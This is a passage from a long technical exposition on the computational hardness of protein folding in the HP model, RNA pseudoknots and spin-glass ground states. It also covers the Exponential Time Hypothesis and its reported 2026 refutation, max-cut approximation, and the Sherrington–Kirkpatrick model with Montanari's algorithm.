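Crescenzi and colleagues reduced from the Hamilton path problem, which is to decide whether a network has a route from a given starting point to a given finishing point that visits every point exactly once. They first proved hardness for a set of separate strings that fold together, then joined the strings into one chain.

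The first step assigns each of the n points a codeword of 8n bits. The codewords of two points differ in 7n/2 places if a line joins the points and in 4n places if not. Such codes exist for networks in which each point has at most four lines. Finding a Hamilton path then means ordering the codewords so that each differs from the next in only 7n/2 places.

The second step encodes the codewords in strings of beads. The construction uses L = 180n¹⁴ strings, divided equally among the points, and all the strings for one point are the same except the two outermost. Each string has a middle part of length L, made mostly of H beads, and a tail of L⁴ P beads at each end. The codeword appears twice in the middle part, spread out, with an H for each 1 and a P for each 0.

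What is the best fold of all these strings? If they stand upright side by side, their middle parts form a nearly solid L × L square of H beads. The P tails cover its top and bottom edges. The two outermost strings belong to the starting and finishing points, and they contain extra groups of four P beads that loop outwards and cover the left and right edges. Losses can then occur only inside the square, where an H in one string faces a P in the next. A small piece might look like this, with each column a string and each letter at the top a point of the network:

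```
a   a   b   b   c   c

H   H   H   H   H   H
P   P   H   H   H   H
H   H   H   H   H   H
H   H   P   P   P   P
H   H   H   H   H   H
```

The strings for a and b differ in two places, so two losses occur where they meet. No losses occur between the strings for b and c, which agree in this piece, or between two strings for the same point. An H directly above a P is not a loss, because the two are consecutive in the chain.

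So the losses measure how much each codeword differs from the next. If the order of the strings follows a Hamilton path, strings for different points meet in n − 1 places. Each adds 2 × 7n/2 losses, because the codeword appears twice, for a total of 7n(n − 1). Wherever two points without a line between them are side by side, the total rises by n. With four points, a Hamilton path gives 84 losses and any other order gives at least 88.

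The rest of the argument is much longer and shows that no other kind of fold can have as few losses. L is so large because this argument requires it. With four points, the square is about 48 billion beads wide and the fold may have at most 84 losses. Crescenzi and colleagues show that with so few losses, the H beads must form an almost perfect square and almost all the strings must run straight from top to bottom. The strings therefore have a fold with at most 7n(n − 1) losses exactly when the network has a Hamilton path.

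A protein is a single chain, however, so the strings must be joined end to end. This fixes their order along the chain, but the best fold may need them in a different order, and on a flat grid the connecting strands could then block one another. Crescenzi and colleagues avoided this by starting from a special kind of planar network and adding diamond-shaped parts, which a route can cross either from north to south or from east to west. The route that crosses them all from east to west is known in advance, and long strands of P beads join the strings in the order it sets. Any route that crosses them from north to south corresponds to a solution of the original problem. The two routes fit together so that the connecting strands never have to cross.

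### A cube in three dimensions

Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that the HP model is also NP-hard on the cubic grid. Their proof, according to Istrail and Lam, reduces from bin packing, which asks whether items of given sizes fit into a given number of equal bins. Bin packing stays NP-complete even if we write each size as a row of marks instead of in digits, so this proof avoids the enormous lengths that weakened the proof based on the partition problem.

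Berger and Leighton used a cube to encode the answer, because a chain of N³ H beads has its lowest energy when it fills an N × N × N cube. For example, a 3 × 3 × 3 cube contains 54 pairs of neighbouring points, and a chain of 27 beads uses 26 of them as its own links, leaving 28 contacts. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a chain with N³ H beads, separated by stretches of P beads, can pack its H beads into a perfect cube.

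A few months later, Crescenzi and colleagues extended their proof to three dimensions. Each corner of the cube necessarily causes one loss, and any further losses come from mismatched codewords just beneath one face.

The HP model is still a drastic simplification. It leaves out the shapes of the amino acids, their electric charges and hydrogen bonds, and allows only right-angled turns. Crescenzi and colleagues cite the argument that the model is worth studying on a flat grid because short chains have a more realistic ratio of surface to interior there than in three dimensions.

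### Hard sequences beside natural ones

By the formulas in the two-dimensional proof, a network of only four points needs a chain of about 5 × 10⁵³ beads, thousands of times the number of atoms in the Earth. The chain's length grows roughly as n⁷⁰, which is acceptable in a reduction because it is polynomial. Only one bead in about 2 × 10³² is an H, whereas natural proteins mix the two kinds throughout. Fraenkel noted that large proteins seem to divide into units of up to about 200 amino acids that fold independently. Another proof might encode networks in much shorter chains, but this one gives no information about chains of 200 beads.

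The chains in the hardness proofs are also not stable, meaning that several folds tie for the lowest energy, as Gupta and colleagues point out. In the chain of Crescenzi and colleagues, for example, the long P tails can take many shapes without changing the energy. Natural proteins generally have one native state, so the known hard sequences differ from them in a basic way. Having one native state does not make natural proteins easy to fold, because a problem could stay hard even if every instance had a unique best answer.

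Unless P = NP, a fast energy-minimising algorithm for proteins would have to exploit some property that the artificial chains of Ngo and Marks lack. Realistic bond lengths and angles would not be enough, because their chains already had them. Ngo and Marks suggested that the property might be compactness. Real proteins contain only very small cavities, which rules out most of the shapes a chain could otherwise take, but nobody knew how this would affect the problem's complexity.

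As far as Ngo and Marks knew, every energy-minimising program of the time accepted their artificial chains as input, so none of them could be both exact and fast on every input it accepted.

Unger and Moult claimed that folding cannot be a search for the global minimum, but their final conclusion was narrower. They wrote that their proof rules out only the hypothesis that every amino-acid sequence folds to its lowest free energy. It does not rule out that evolution has kept only sequences for which the minimum is easy to reach, or that the folding pathway determines the final shape, whether or not that shape is the minimum. Ruling out even the first hypothesis requires assuming that P ≠ NP and that computers can simulate folding without an exponential slowdown.

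### Changing the lattice or the forces

Hardness in a simple model does not automatically carry over to a more realistic one. Unger and Moult reasoned that if their simplified model was hard, realistic models would be harder still. Istrail and Lam call this a fallacy. A more general problem is at least as hard only if it still includes the original hard instances. A more detailed model usually also adds constraints, which may exclude the hard instances or help an algorithm find the answer. In the HP model, for instance, the best approximation guarantees are for chains with side chains, although these look more complicated.

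Istrail and Lam note that NP-completeness results are seldom robust, and that adding 1 to the quantity to be optimised can make a hard problem easy or an easy one hard. *Robust Proofs of NP-Hardness for Protein-Folding* (Hart and Istrail, 1997) addresses this problem. By Istrail and Lam's summary, it shows that some folding models stay NP-hard when the lattice, the energy function or the type of chain changes. The lattice can be any Bravais lattice, a repeating grid in which every point has the same surroundings. The energy can depend on the distances between amino acids, and the chain can be a plain string of beads or have side chains.

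This makes it much less likely that hardness depends on using a square grid. But the theorem covers models built to have this property, and does not show that the HP model itself is hard on every lattice. In 2005, Gupta and colleagues still listed the hardness of the HP model on triangular and diamond lattices as an open problem.

### Placing side chains and designing sequences

Predicting a protein's shape often involves the smaller task of placing its side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone, once the backbone's path is known. Each amino acid's side chain takes one of a few preferred positions, called rotamers. The best combination of rotamers has the lowest total energy, which is the sum of a term for each side chain and a term for each pair of side chains.

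Choosing the rotamers that minimise a protein's energy is NP-hard if the pair energies can be anything. Deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour is NP-complete. Each point can be represented by an amino acid with three numbered rotamers, with 1 unit of energy added whenever two amino acids joined by a line use rotamers with the same number. The minimum energy is then zero exactly when three colours are enough. This is in effect a spin glass in which each spin has three states.

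In a real protein, a side chain touches only its neighbours, and geometry determines which rotamers clash. In 1992, Ngo and Marks raised the open question of whether such restrictions make the problem easier. They noted that some problems become easy when each part interacts with only a few others, while some stay hard. In 1999, Akutsu published a proof that side-chain packing is NP-hard, using a reduction from 3-SAT. Istrail and Lam describe the model in that reduction as artificial.

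Protein design is the problem of finding a sequence for a target shape. In the most common computational version, the backbone is fixed and the program chooses both an amino acid and a rotamer at every position to minimise the energy. Side-chain placement is the special case in which each position allows only one amino acid. *Protein Design is NP-hard* (Pierce and Winfree, 2002) gives a simple proof that the fixed-backbone design problem is NP-hard.

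A sequence with low energy in the target shape may have even lower energy in another shape, so a designer also has to make sure that the target is the sequence's lowest-energy shape, and preferably the only one. Gupta and colleagues reported that the complexity of this problem was unknown even in the HP model, though researchers expected it to be NP-hard. In a simpler version, the number of H beads is fixed and the designer only has to place them so that the target shape has as many contacts as possible. This version can be solved in polynomial time on a two-dimensional grid but is NP-hard on the cubic grid.

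Some targets are nonetheless easy to design for. Gupta and colleagues extended the twelve-bead fold above with tiles of ten beads, four H and six P, which together can closely approximate any flat shape. The filled shape is always one of the finished sequence's best folds, because every H bead makes its maximum of two contacts. They proved that it is the only best fold for straight rows of tiles and rows with one bend, and they found the same by computer search for more than 20,000 other structures. A designer can choose targets that suit the method, but someone predicting the shape of a natural protein cannot choose its sequence.

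### RNA with and without crossings

RNA is a chain of four kinds of base, some of which pair up when the chain folds back on itself. The list of pairs is its secondary structure. If no two pairs cross, we can write the structure with brackets, as in ((..)), where each opening bracket pairs with its closing one and each dot is an unpaired base. The best such structure is easy to find. In the simplest version, which just counts pairs, let M(i, j) be the largest number of pairs possible between positions i and j. Base i is either unpaired or paired with some later base k, so

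M(i, j) = max { M(i+1, j), 1 + M(i+1, k−1) + M(k+1, j) }

where k runs over the bases up to j that can pair with base i. A pair between i and k divides the rest of the stretch into an inside and an outside, which we can solve separately. There are about n²/2 stretches and at most n choices of k for each, so the work grows as n³. The same method handles more realistic energies, as long as they are sums of local terms.

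A pseudoknot is a structure in which one pair starts inside another and ends outside it, as in ([..)]. The inside and outside of a pair are then not independent, so the formula fails. Many working RNA molecules contain pseudoknots. Lyngsø and Pedersen, in *Pseudoknots in RNA Secondary Structures*, proved that finding the minimum-energy structure is NP-complete for a large class of reasonable energy models if every kind of pseudoknot is allowed.

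Restricting the kinds of crossing makes the problem tractable again. The leading program in 2004 handled a restricted class of pseudoknots in time that grows as n⁶. *Design, implementation and evaluation of a practical pseudoknot folding algorithm* (2004) defines another restricted class and presents an algorithm that finds the best structure within it in time that grows as n⁴. A molecule ten times as long then takes 10,000 times the work instead of a million times.

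## How fast the cost grows and what an approximate answer costs

A proof that a problem is NP-hard does not show how fast the time needed to solve it grows. That time might double with every added spin, or it might grow much more slowly and still outgrow every polynomial. For spins on a lattice and beads on a grid, it grows far more slowly than the time needed to try every arrangement.

### Solving a lattice one layer at a time

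Trying every configuration of n spins takes 2ⁿ steps. A lattice allows a better method because each spin interacts only with its neighbours. If we build a block from the bottom up, the spins we add later touch only the exposed spins, the top one in each column. So for each arrangement of the exposed spins, we need to store only the lowest energy that the part built so far can have.

When a new spin t goes on top of a spin s, all the neighbours of s are in place, and we can settle the value of s for good. The new entry in the table is the smaller of the two values, for s = +1 and s = −1, of

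old entry − J·s·t

plus the energy of the bonds between t and any neighbours already in its own layer.

Take a square of four spins, with a and b in the bottom row, c above a and d above b. The bonds have strength 1 and favour agreement, except for the one between c and d, so the square is frustrated. Turning over all the spins leaves the energy unchanged, so two columns are enough:

| Exposed spins | Lowest energy if they agree | Lowest energy if they differ |
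|---|---|---|
| a and b | −1 | +1 |
| c and b | −2 | 0 |
| c and d | −2 | −2 |

The ground-state energy is −2, as expected for a square that must break one of its four bonds.

A cube of n spins has n^(2/3) exposed spins at any time, so the table has 2^(n^(2/3)) entries, and we update it n times. A 10 × 10 × 10 block needs about 2¹⁰⁰ (10³⁰) entries, whereas trying every configuration would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (10³⁰¹) trials. No computer can store 10³⁰ entries, but a 6 × 6 × 6 block needs only 2³⁶, or 69 billion. On a square grid the exponent is √n, so a 30 × 30 grid in a magnetic field, one of Barahona's hard cases, needs about a billion entries.

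### A comparable algorithm for chains

Fu and Wang (2004), in *A 2^(O(n^(1−1/d) log n)) Time Algorithm for d-Dimensional Protein Folding in the HP-Model*, found a similar saving for folding. The O in the title means "at most a constant times", n is the number of beads and d is the dimension of the grid, so in three dimensions the exponent is again n^(2/3), apart from the logarithm. The algorithm uses the separators named in the title of the journal version, *Geometric Separators and Their Applications to Protein Folding in the HP-Model* (2007). A separator is a cut through the fold that passes through few beads and leaves a fair share of the others on each side. The algorithm tries every way the chain could cross the cut, then cuts each side separately in the same way. The extra logarithm arises because each point on the cut could hold any of the n beads, whereas a spin on a boundary has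 only two possible values. With k points on the cut, there are up to nᵏ possibilities, which is 2^(k log n).

Steinhofel, Skaliotis and Albrecht, in *Stochastic protein folding simulation in the D-dimensional HP-Model*, point out that this bound is close to an estimate that real folding times grow roughly as e^(λn^(2/3)) for some constant λ. Fu and Wang's bound applies to finding the best fold of any possible chain, including the artificial ones in the hardness proofs, while the estimate concerns how long real folding takes, so the similar exponents are not evidence that a protein carries out such a search.

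### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

The layer method works because a lattice has a small cross-section. A 3-SAT formula may not have one, since its clauses can link any variables. For decades, every known algorithm for 3-SAT took at least cⁿ steps for some constant c above 1, where n is the number of variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that there is a constant δ > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps. Researchers have used this conjecture, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), to derive hundreds of lower bounds for other problems.

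AI models at two companies refuted ETH in October 2026. OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October, with an algorithm that takes

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. Anthropic posted a second refutation the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether there are any, and both results have formal proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step.

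In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one version of OpenAI's method using an example with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, we can't count the good settings for each rule separately and multiply. The method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, and scores each setting by arithmetic. The total score is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the total is the product of two separate counts, 3 × 1 = 3. The line has slope −2, so following it back to T = 0 gives 5, the number of settings that obey both original rules.

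For a large formula, the total is a polynomial of much higher degree in T. The algorithm evaluates this polynomial at several values of T where the formula almost splits into small parts, then uses the results to reconstruct its value at T = 0. Most of the difficulty is in computing the slopes and higher rates of change, because these still involve several parts at once.

The saving grows extremely slowly. If the constant hidden by the O were 1, the exponent in the running time bound would still be a little over half of n for a formula with 10²³ variables, about the number of atoms in ten grams of iron. Dias and Lima calculate that with a constant of 3, the bound would beat trying every assignment only beyond about 10¹²⁶ variables. Using the tests and parameters in OpenAI's paper, Szeider shows in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version achieving the stated bound is an exhaustive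 search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

Anthropic's algorithm also needs enormous inputs to improve on earlier ones. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) considers counting satisfying assignments for formulas with as many clauses as variables. The bound as published overtakes the best earlier algorithms at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lower that to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

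### What the refutation changes for spins and chains

The refutation changes what is known about spin glasses on general networks with few bonds per spin, where there may be no small cross-section to exploit. It gives nothing new for cubic lattices, because the layer method already has an exponent of n^(2/3), which is far smaller than n/√log n for large n.

Consider a ±J spin glass, in which every bond has strength 1 and favours either agreement or opposition, with n spins and m bonds on any network. We can turn its ground-state problem into 3-SAT with a logic circuit that counts satisfied bonds:

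1. For each bond, a gate reads the two spins and outputs 1 if they satisfy the bond.
2. Adders combine these m bits into a binary total. A full adder takes three bits of equal place value and returns two, a sum and a carry. Each one reduces the number of bits by one, so the circuit needs fewer than m of them, plus a few smaller adders to finish each binary digit.
3. A final part compares the total with a target k, which takes about log m gates.

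Each gate becomes a fixed number of clauses with a fixed number of new variables. The formula's size is proportional to n + m, and it is satisfiable exactly when some configuration satisfies at least k bonds. The largest such k gives the ground-state energy, m − 2k. If m is at most a fixed multiple of n, the numbers of variables and clauses are proportional to n, and OpenAI's bound for that case gives a running time of 2^(O(n/√log n)).

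An algorithm this fast for sparse spin glasses would have contradicted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), because translating 3-SAT into triangles of spins takes only a fixed number of spins and bonds per clause.

Majdoddin notes that either refutation has this consequence for the problem of satisfying as many two-variable clauses as possible, and also gives a more direct route. A modified version of Anthropic's algorithm counts the assignments that satisfy exactly j clauses, for every j. It can be applied to spins because a bond that favours agreement can be written as two clauses, "a or not-b" and "not-a or b". Both are true if the spins agree, and only one is true if they differ. The algorithm therefore gives the number of configurations at every energy, which determines the partition function at every temperature.

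Dense networks do not benefit, because Majdoddin's bound is below 2ⁿ only when the number of bonds grows more slowly than n√log n, and a network in which every spin interacts with every other has about n²/2 bonds. Chains do not benefit under the obvious encoding either, because recording the position of each bead takes about log n bits. The formula therefore has about n log n variables, which cancels the saving. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for network problems whose solution must be connected. In any case, Fu and Wang's algorithm for chains is already much faster than the new bound.

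ETH used to provide evidence against large improvements on bounds such as n^(2/3) for the cubic lattice. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt published in 1990. An equivalent form of this hypothesis states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it because √log n grows more slowly than any positive power of n.

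Under this hypothesis, several problems on three-dimensional grids, such as finding a closed route that visits every point once, have no algorithm whose running time has an exponent of n^(2/3−ε). The proofs fit a formula with s variables and clauses into a grid of about s^(3/2) points. The grid can't be much smaller, because a tangled formula needs about s connections through the middle of the cube, where the cross-section has only n^(2/3) points. Ignoring constants, a cube of 1,000 points has room for a formula of size 100, which matches the exponent in the layer method's 2¹⁰⁰ states. Brunner and colleagues do not list spin glasses among these problems, but the chains of bonds in Barahona's three-dimensional proof have to pass through the same cross-section, so an exponent of about n^(2/3) is probably close to the best possible for spin glasses too.

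### P versus NP is still open

Subexponential time is still far from polynomial time, and the refutation does not apply to all NP problems, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithms to help. A subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^(o(1))) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and the new algorithms are far slower than that. Fortnow also warns that a lower bound derived from ETH may still be true, even though its proof no longer holds.

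In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs use.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of AI proofs on 372 open problems. Fortnow wrote the next day in *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought an answer to P versus NP closer. In December, he wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that he expects no proof in his lifetime, because proving P ≠ NP requires showing that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every setting of a neural network's weights, and there is no good approach to doing that.

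### Cutting a lattice into blocks

To get an approximate answer for a large cubic lattice, we can cut it into blocks of side b and solve each block exactly, ignoring the bonds between blocks. The cuts remove at most one bond for every b spins in each of the three directions, so they remove at most 3n/b bonds from a lattice of n spins.

If every coupling has strength at most J and there is no field, the energy of our solution is at most 3J/b per spin above the minimum. We minimised each block separately, so the true ground state can't have less energy inside the blocks than our solution does. The removed bonds can lower the ground state's energy by at most J each, or 3nJ/b in total. We can also ensure that these bonds don't raise the energy of our solution. Flipping every spin in a block leaves its internal energy unchanged but reverses the sign of the energy of the bonds around it. We can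 therefore put the blocks back one at a time, orienting each so that the energies of its bonds to the blocks already in place add up to zero or less.

For a fixed b, the total work grows only in proportion to n. But the layer method needs 2^(b²) states for each block, so halving the error squares that number twice:

| Side of block | Largest error per spin, in units of J | States per block |
|---|---|---|
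| 3 | 1 | 512 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 0.3 | 10³⁰ |
| 100 | 0.03 | 10³⁰¹⁰ |

The energy would be −3J per spin if every bond were satisfied, so the error in the last row is about 1% of that. Cutting the lattice into tall columns instead of cubes reduces the error to 2J/b for the same number of states, because the layer method can continue up a column of any height, but the general trend stays the same. These figures are worst-case guarantees, and the actual error may be much smaller.

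An approximate solution with a small energy error could also differ from the ground state in many places. An error of 0.3J per spin in a block of 1,000 spins adds up to 300J, whereas flipping one spin changes the energy by at most 12J.

### Guaranteed folds in the HP model

Hart and Istrail proved their guarantee for three-dimensional folds using the chessboard rule, by which an H bead at an odd position in the chain can touch only H beads at even positions. X is the number of H beads at odd positions or the number at even positions, whichever is smaller. On a flat grid, a bead inside the chain has two sides free for contacts, so the best fold has at most 2X contacts, apart from a small correction for the ends.

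The algorithm looks for a point at which to fold the chain so that one side has at least X/2 odd H beads and the other has at least X/2 even ones. It lines up each group along a straight edge, loops the rest of the chain outwards and puts the two edges together. This gives about X/2 contacts, a quarter of the maximum. For the twelve-bead chain PHPPHPPHPPHP, X = 2 and the upper bound is four contacts, which the best fold achieves, but the simplest version of the algorithm guarantees only one.

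In three dimensions, each bead has four free sides and the upper bound rises to 4X. Hart and Istrail's algorithm divides the two edges into shorter pieces and stacks them, so that most of the lined-up beads touch three others. This gives about 3X/2 contacts for long chains, or three-eighths of that upper bound. The running time is proportional to the chain's length.

Progress since then has been modest. *FoldingZero* (2018) cites an approximation guarantee of one-third on the two-dimensional grid. *Protein Folding in the 2D HP Model* (Lyngsø and Pedersen, 1999) tried three generalisations of the best algorithm of the time and proved that two of them do not improve its worst-case ratio.

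These guarantees are of little use for predicting a native state, because the algorithm folds every sequence into a hairpin or a stack of hairpins.

### Maximum cut and the Unique Games Conjecture

On general networks, the best-studied approximation problem is maximum cut, the problem behind Barahona's three-dimensional proof. Dividing the points into two groups at random cuts half the lines on average. Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method in the 1990s:

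1. Replace each two-valued spin with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction in a space of many dimensions.
2. Choose the directions to maximise the sum of (1 − cos θ)/2 over all lines, where θ is the angle between the arrows at the two ends. A standard efficient algorithm can do this, and the result is at least as large as the best cut.
3. Slice the space in half with a random flat surface through the origin, and group the points by the side on which their arrows lie.

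The slice separates two arrows at angle θ with probability θ/π. This probability is always at least about 0.878 times the pair's score, (1 − cos θ)/2, and the ratio is lowest near 134°. On average, the method therefore cuts at least 0.878 times as many lines as the best division. For the frustrated triangle, the three arrows point 120° apart and their total score is 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. Almost every slice separates two of the three pairs, which is the most any division can separate.

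In 2007, Subhash Khot and colleagues showed that guaranteeing more than 0.878 of the maximum cut is NP-hard if Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is true. In a unique game, each point of a network receives one of a fixed number of labels, and each line has a rule that pairs every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. A ±J spin glass is the case with two labels. The conjecture is that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to tell networks where some labelling obeys nearly all the rules from networks where every labelling breaks nearly all of them.

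OpenAI's release of 6 October included a proof of the conjecture, also checked in Lean. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists both this proof and a separate one that establishes the maximum cut result without the conjecture. The second proof shows that guaranteeing a fixed ratio is NP-hard for every ratio above the Goemans–Williamson constant, even on simple networks whose lines all have equal weight.

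This limit applies to networks with arbitrary connections. For a cubic lattice with couplings of ±1, cutting the lattice into columns gives a better approximation. Cutting it into columns b spins wide removes at most 2/(3b) of the bonds, and the loss in satisfied bonds is at most half the number removed. Since the best configuration satisfies at least half of all bonds, the result satisfies at least 1 − 2/(3b) times as many as the best. This ratio is 0.889 for b = 6, which is above 0.878, and wider columns bring it as close to 1 as we like. *An EPTAS for Max-Cut on Interval Graphs* (2026) proves that any fixed accuracy is also possible for networks whose points are intervals on a line, joined where they overlap.

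### From cuts to energies

A good ratio for cuts can correspond to a poor ratio for energies. If every bond is opposing and has strength 1, a cut of size c has energy m − 2c. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds and compare two networks:

| Best cut | Lowest energy | Guaranteed cut | Energy of guaranteed cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | −400 | 615 | −230 |
| 560 | −120 | 492 | +16 |

In the first network, the ratio guarantees less than 60% of the lowest energy. In the second, it allows a positive energy, which is worse than the average of zero for spins set at random. The ratio guarantees an energy below that average only if the best cut contains more than about 57% of the bonds.

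The result is different again when an approximation is judged by how many bonds it breaks, although a ground state also minimises that number. Another proof in OpenAI's collection shows that approximating the smallest number of broken bonds within any fixed factor is NP-hard on general networks. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to break at most a hundred times as many bonds as the best configuration, even though an algorithm can guarantee to satisfy nearly 88% as many.

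The difference between approximating a cut and approximating an energy matters most in dense spin glasses with random couplings. When every spin interacts with every other, even the best configuration satisfies only slightly more than half of the bonds, so the 0.878 guarantee is no better than choosing the spins at random. Algorithms that come close to the lowest energy of these spin glasses have to exploit the randomness of the couplings.

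## Random spin glasses: theory of the typical instance

Theorists model the random couplings of a real spin glass by drawing them from a probability distribution and studying what holds for almost every draw. The best-understood case has no geometry, because every spin interacts with every other.

### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model and Parisi's formula

David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick introduced the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model in 1975. Its energy is the Ising energy without a field, −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ, summed over all pairs of the n spins. Each coupling Jᵢⱼ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. A typical coupling therefore has strength about 1/√n, which keeps the total energy proportional to n.

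A random configuration has an energy per spin close to zero, while the ground state of nearly every large instance has an energy per spin of about −0.763. If all bonds have strength 1/√n and random signs, the fraction of bonds the ground state satisfies is about ½ + 0.763/√n, or 50.8% for 10,000 spins.

The number comes from a formula that Giorgio Parisi proposed around 1980 and Michel Talagrand proved more than 25 years later. At zero temperature, it gives the size of the ground-state energy per spin as the smallest possible value of

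Φ(0, 0) − ½ ∫ t γ(t) dt

Here γ can be any function that is never negative and never decreases as t runs from 0 to 1, as long as its integral is finite. Φ depends on γ through the equation

∂Φ/∂t + ½ ∂²Φ/∂x² + ½ γ(t) (∂Φ/∂x)² = 0, with Φ(1, x) = |x|

The variable x is the field that all the other spins exert on one spin, and the spin contributes |x| by aligning with it. If γ is zero everywhere, the equation describes how heat spreads, and Φ(0, 0) is the average absolute value of a draw from a standard normal distribution, √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. A constant γ of 0.82 gives 0.769, and the best γ, which rises continuously, gives 0.763.

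Parisi's formula predicts the ground-state energy per spin of a large instance without using its couplings, but it does not provide a configuration with that energy.

The best γ also describes how similar the low-energy configurations are to one another. The overlap of two configurations is the fraction of spins on which they agree minus the fraction on which they differ, so two configurations that agree on eight spins out of ten have an overlap of 0.6. For every value t at which γ increases, there are pairs of configurations with nearly the lowest energy and an overlap of about t.

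### Montanari's algorithm

Finding good configurations for a network like this is very hard in the worst case. Unless a standard complexity assumption fails, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the optimum for every table of couplings. Good configurations are much easier to find when the couplings are random. A simple method treats the table of couplings as a matrix, finds the unit vector that the matrix stretches most, and sets each spin to the sign of the matching entry in that vector. It reaches an energy of about −0.637 per spin, or 83% of the optimum.

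Montanari (2018), in *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian*, gave an algorithm that reaches any fixed fraction below 100%. It takes a constant times n² steps, where the constant depends on the fraction. Just reading the couplings also takes time proportional to n².

The algorithm gives every spin a magnetisation, a number between −1 and 1 that records how far the spin leans towards down or up. All magnetisations start near zero and change in many small steps. In the zero-temperature version, which El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke developed, each step works roughly as follows:

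1. Multiply the matrix of couplings by the latest changes in the magnetisations. The result is the pull that those changes exert on each spin.
2. Subtract a correction for echoes, the part of a spin's own earlier influence that returns to it through the other spins. The corrected pulls behave like fresh draws from a bell curve, independent of the earlier ones.
3. Add each pull to the spin's running field x, along with a small drift determined by γ.
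4. Set the spin's new magnetisation to the slope of Φ at x.

The algorithm starts at the centre of an n-dimensional cube whose corners are the spin configurations, and moves outwards in steps nearly at right angles to one another. At time t, the average squared magnetisation is t, so by t = 1 almost every magnetisation is close to −1 or 1.

A final pass visits the spins in turn and sets each one to +1 or −1, matching the sign of the field from the other spins. This cannot raise the energy, because the energy is linear in each magnetisation when the others are fixed.

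The steps follow this schedule because γ is not constant over any interval of t. If it were, the average squared magnetisation could depart from t there, and the algorithm could finish short of the optimum. Montanari had to assume the finite-temperature version of this property, which physicists call full replica symmetry breaking. Physicists had believed in it for decades, and precise numerical solutions supported it.

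Zhou has since proved full replica symmetry breaking just below the critical temperature, where the glassy phase begins, in *Existence of Full Replica Symmetry Breaking for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* (2025). Lopatto used language models to help extend the proof to every temperature below the critical one in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2026). Chen's *FRSB in the SK spin glass* (2026) then covered zero temperature with a proof that ChatGPT 5.6 wrote from Chen's prompts. A Lean check confirms Chen's main theorems, but it assumes seven inputs. Together, these results verify the assumptions behind both versions of the algorithm when there is no magnetic field.

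An earlier analysis of Montanari's version bounded the running time by a function that grows exponentially with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted relative error. Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model*, reduced the running time to a constant times n²/ε, so making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as long. Much of the reduction comes from reusing each matrix multiplication for several small steps, which their model GPT-6.1 Sol proposed. The running time excludes computing γ and Φ, but these are the same for every instance.

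Even this version does not find the exact ground state. Its guarantee applies only when n is at least of order 1/ε², so the permitted error in the total energy is always at least of order √n. With an error that large, many spins can differ from their ground-state values.

According to a proof in *OpenAI Math Collection*, the quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA), which alternates two kinds of quantum operation, also reaches the optimal energy per spin. The result holds in the limit where first the number of spins and then the number of rounds of operations goes to infinity. Herman and colleagues note that the proof gives no estimate of how many rounds are needed to reach a given accuracy.

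### Exact answers can be hard on average

Gamarnik and Kizildag (2018), in *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average*, proved that the partition function Z is hard to compute exactly for typical couplings in a version of the model with random fields. An efficient algorithm that computes Z exactly for even a small share of instances, such as one in n², would lead to an efficient algorithm for all of them. That would imply P = #P, and therefore P = NP, where #P is the class of problems that count certificates instead of asking whether one exists.

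The proof uses the fact that multiplying Z by a suitable factor turns it into a polynomial. For two spins and no field, Z = 2x + 2/x, where x = e^(J/kT), and multiplying by x gives 2x² + 2. For more spins, we can draw a line from any instance we want to solve to a random one, doing the arithmetic modulo a large prime. The other points on the line look like random instances, so the supposed algorithm gives the correct value at some of them. An error-correcting method can recover the whole polynomial from these values, even when many of the others are wrong. The polynomial's value at the starting point then gives Z for the original instance.

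The partition function Z is easy to approximate, because Parisi's formula gives the limit of (log Z)/n for almost every instance without any search. The hard part is computing the exact digits of Z, which no laboratory measurement of a magnet would reveal. The hardness proof does not show that exact ground states are hard to find in typical instances.

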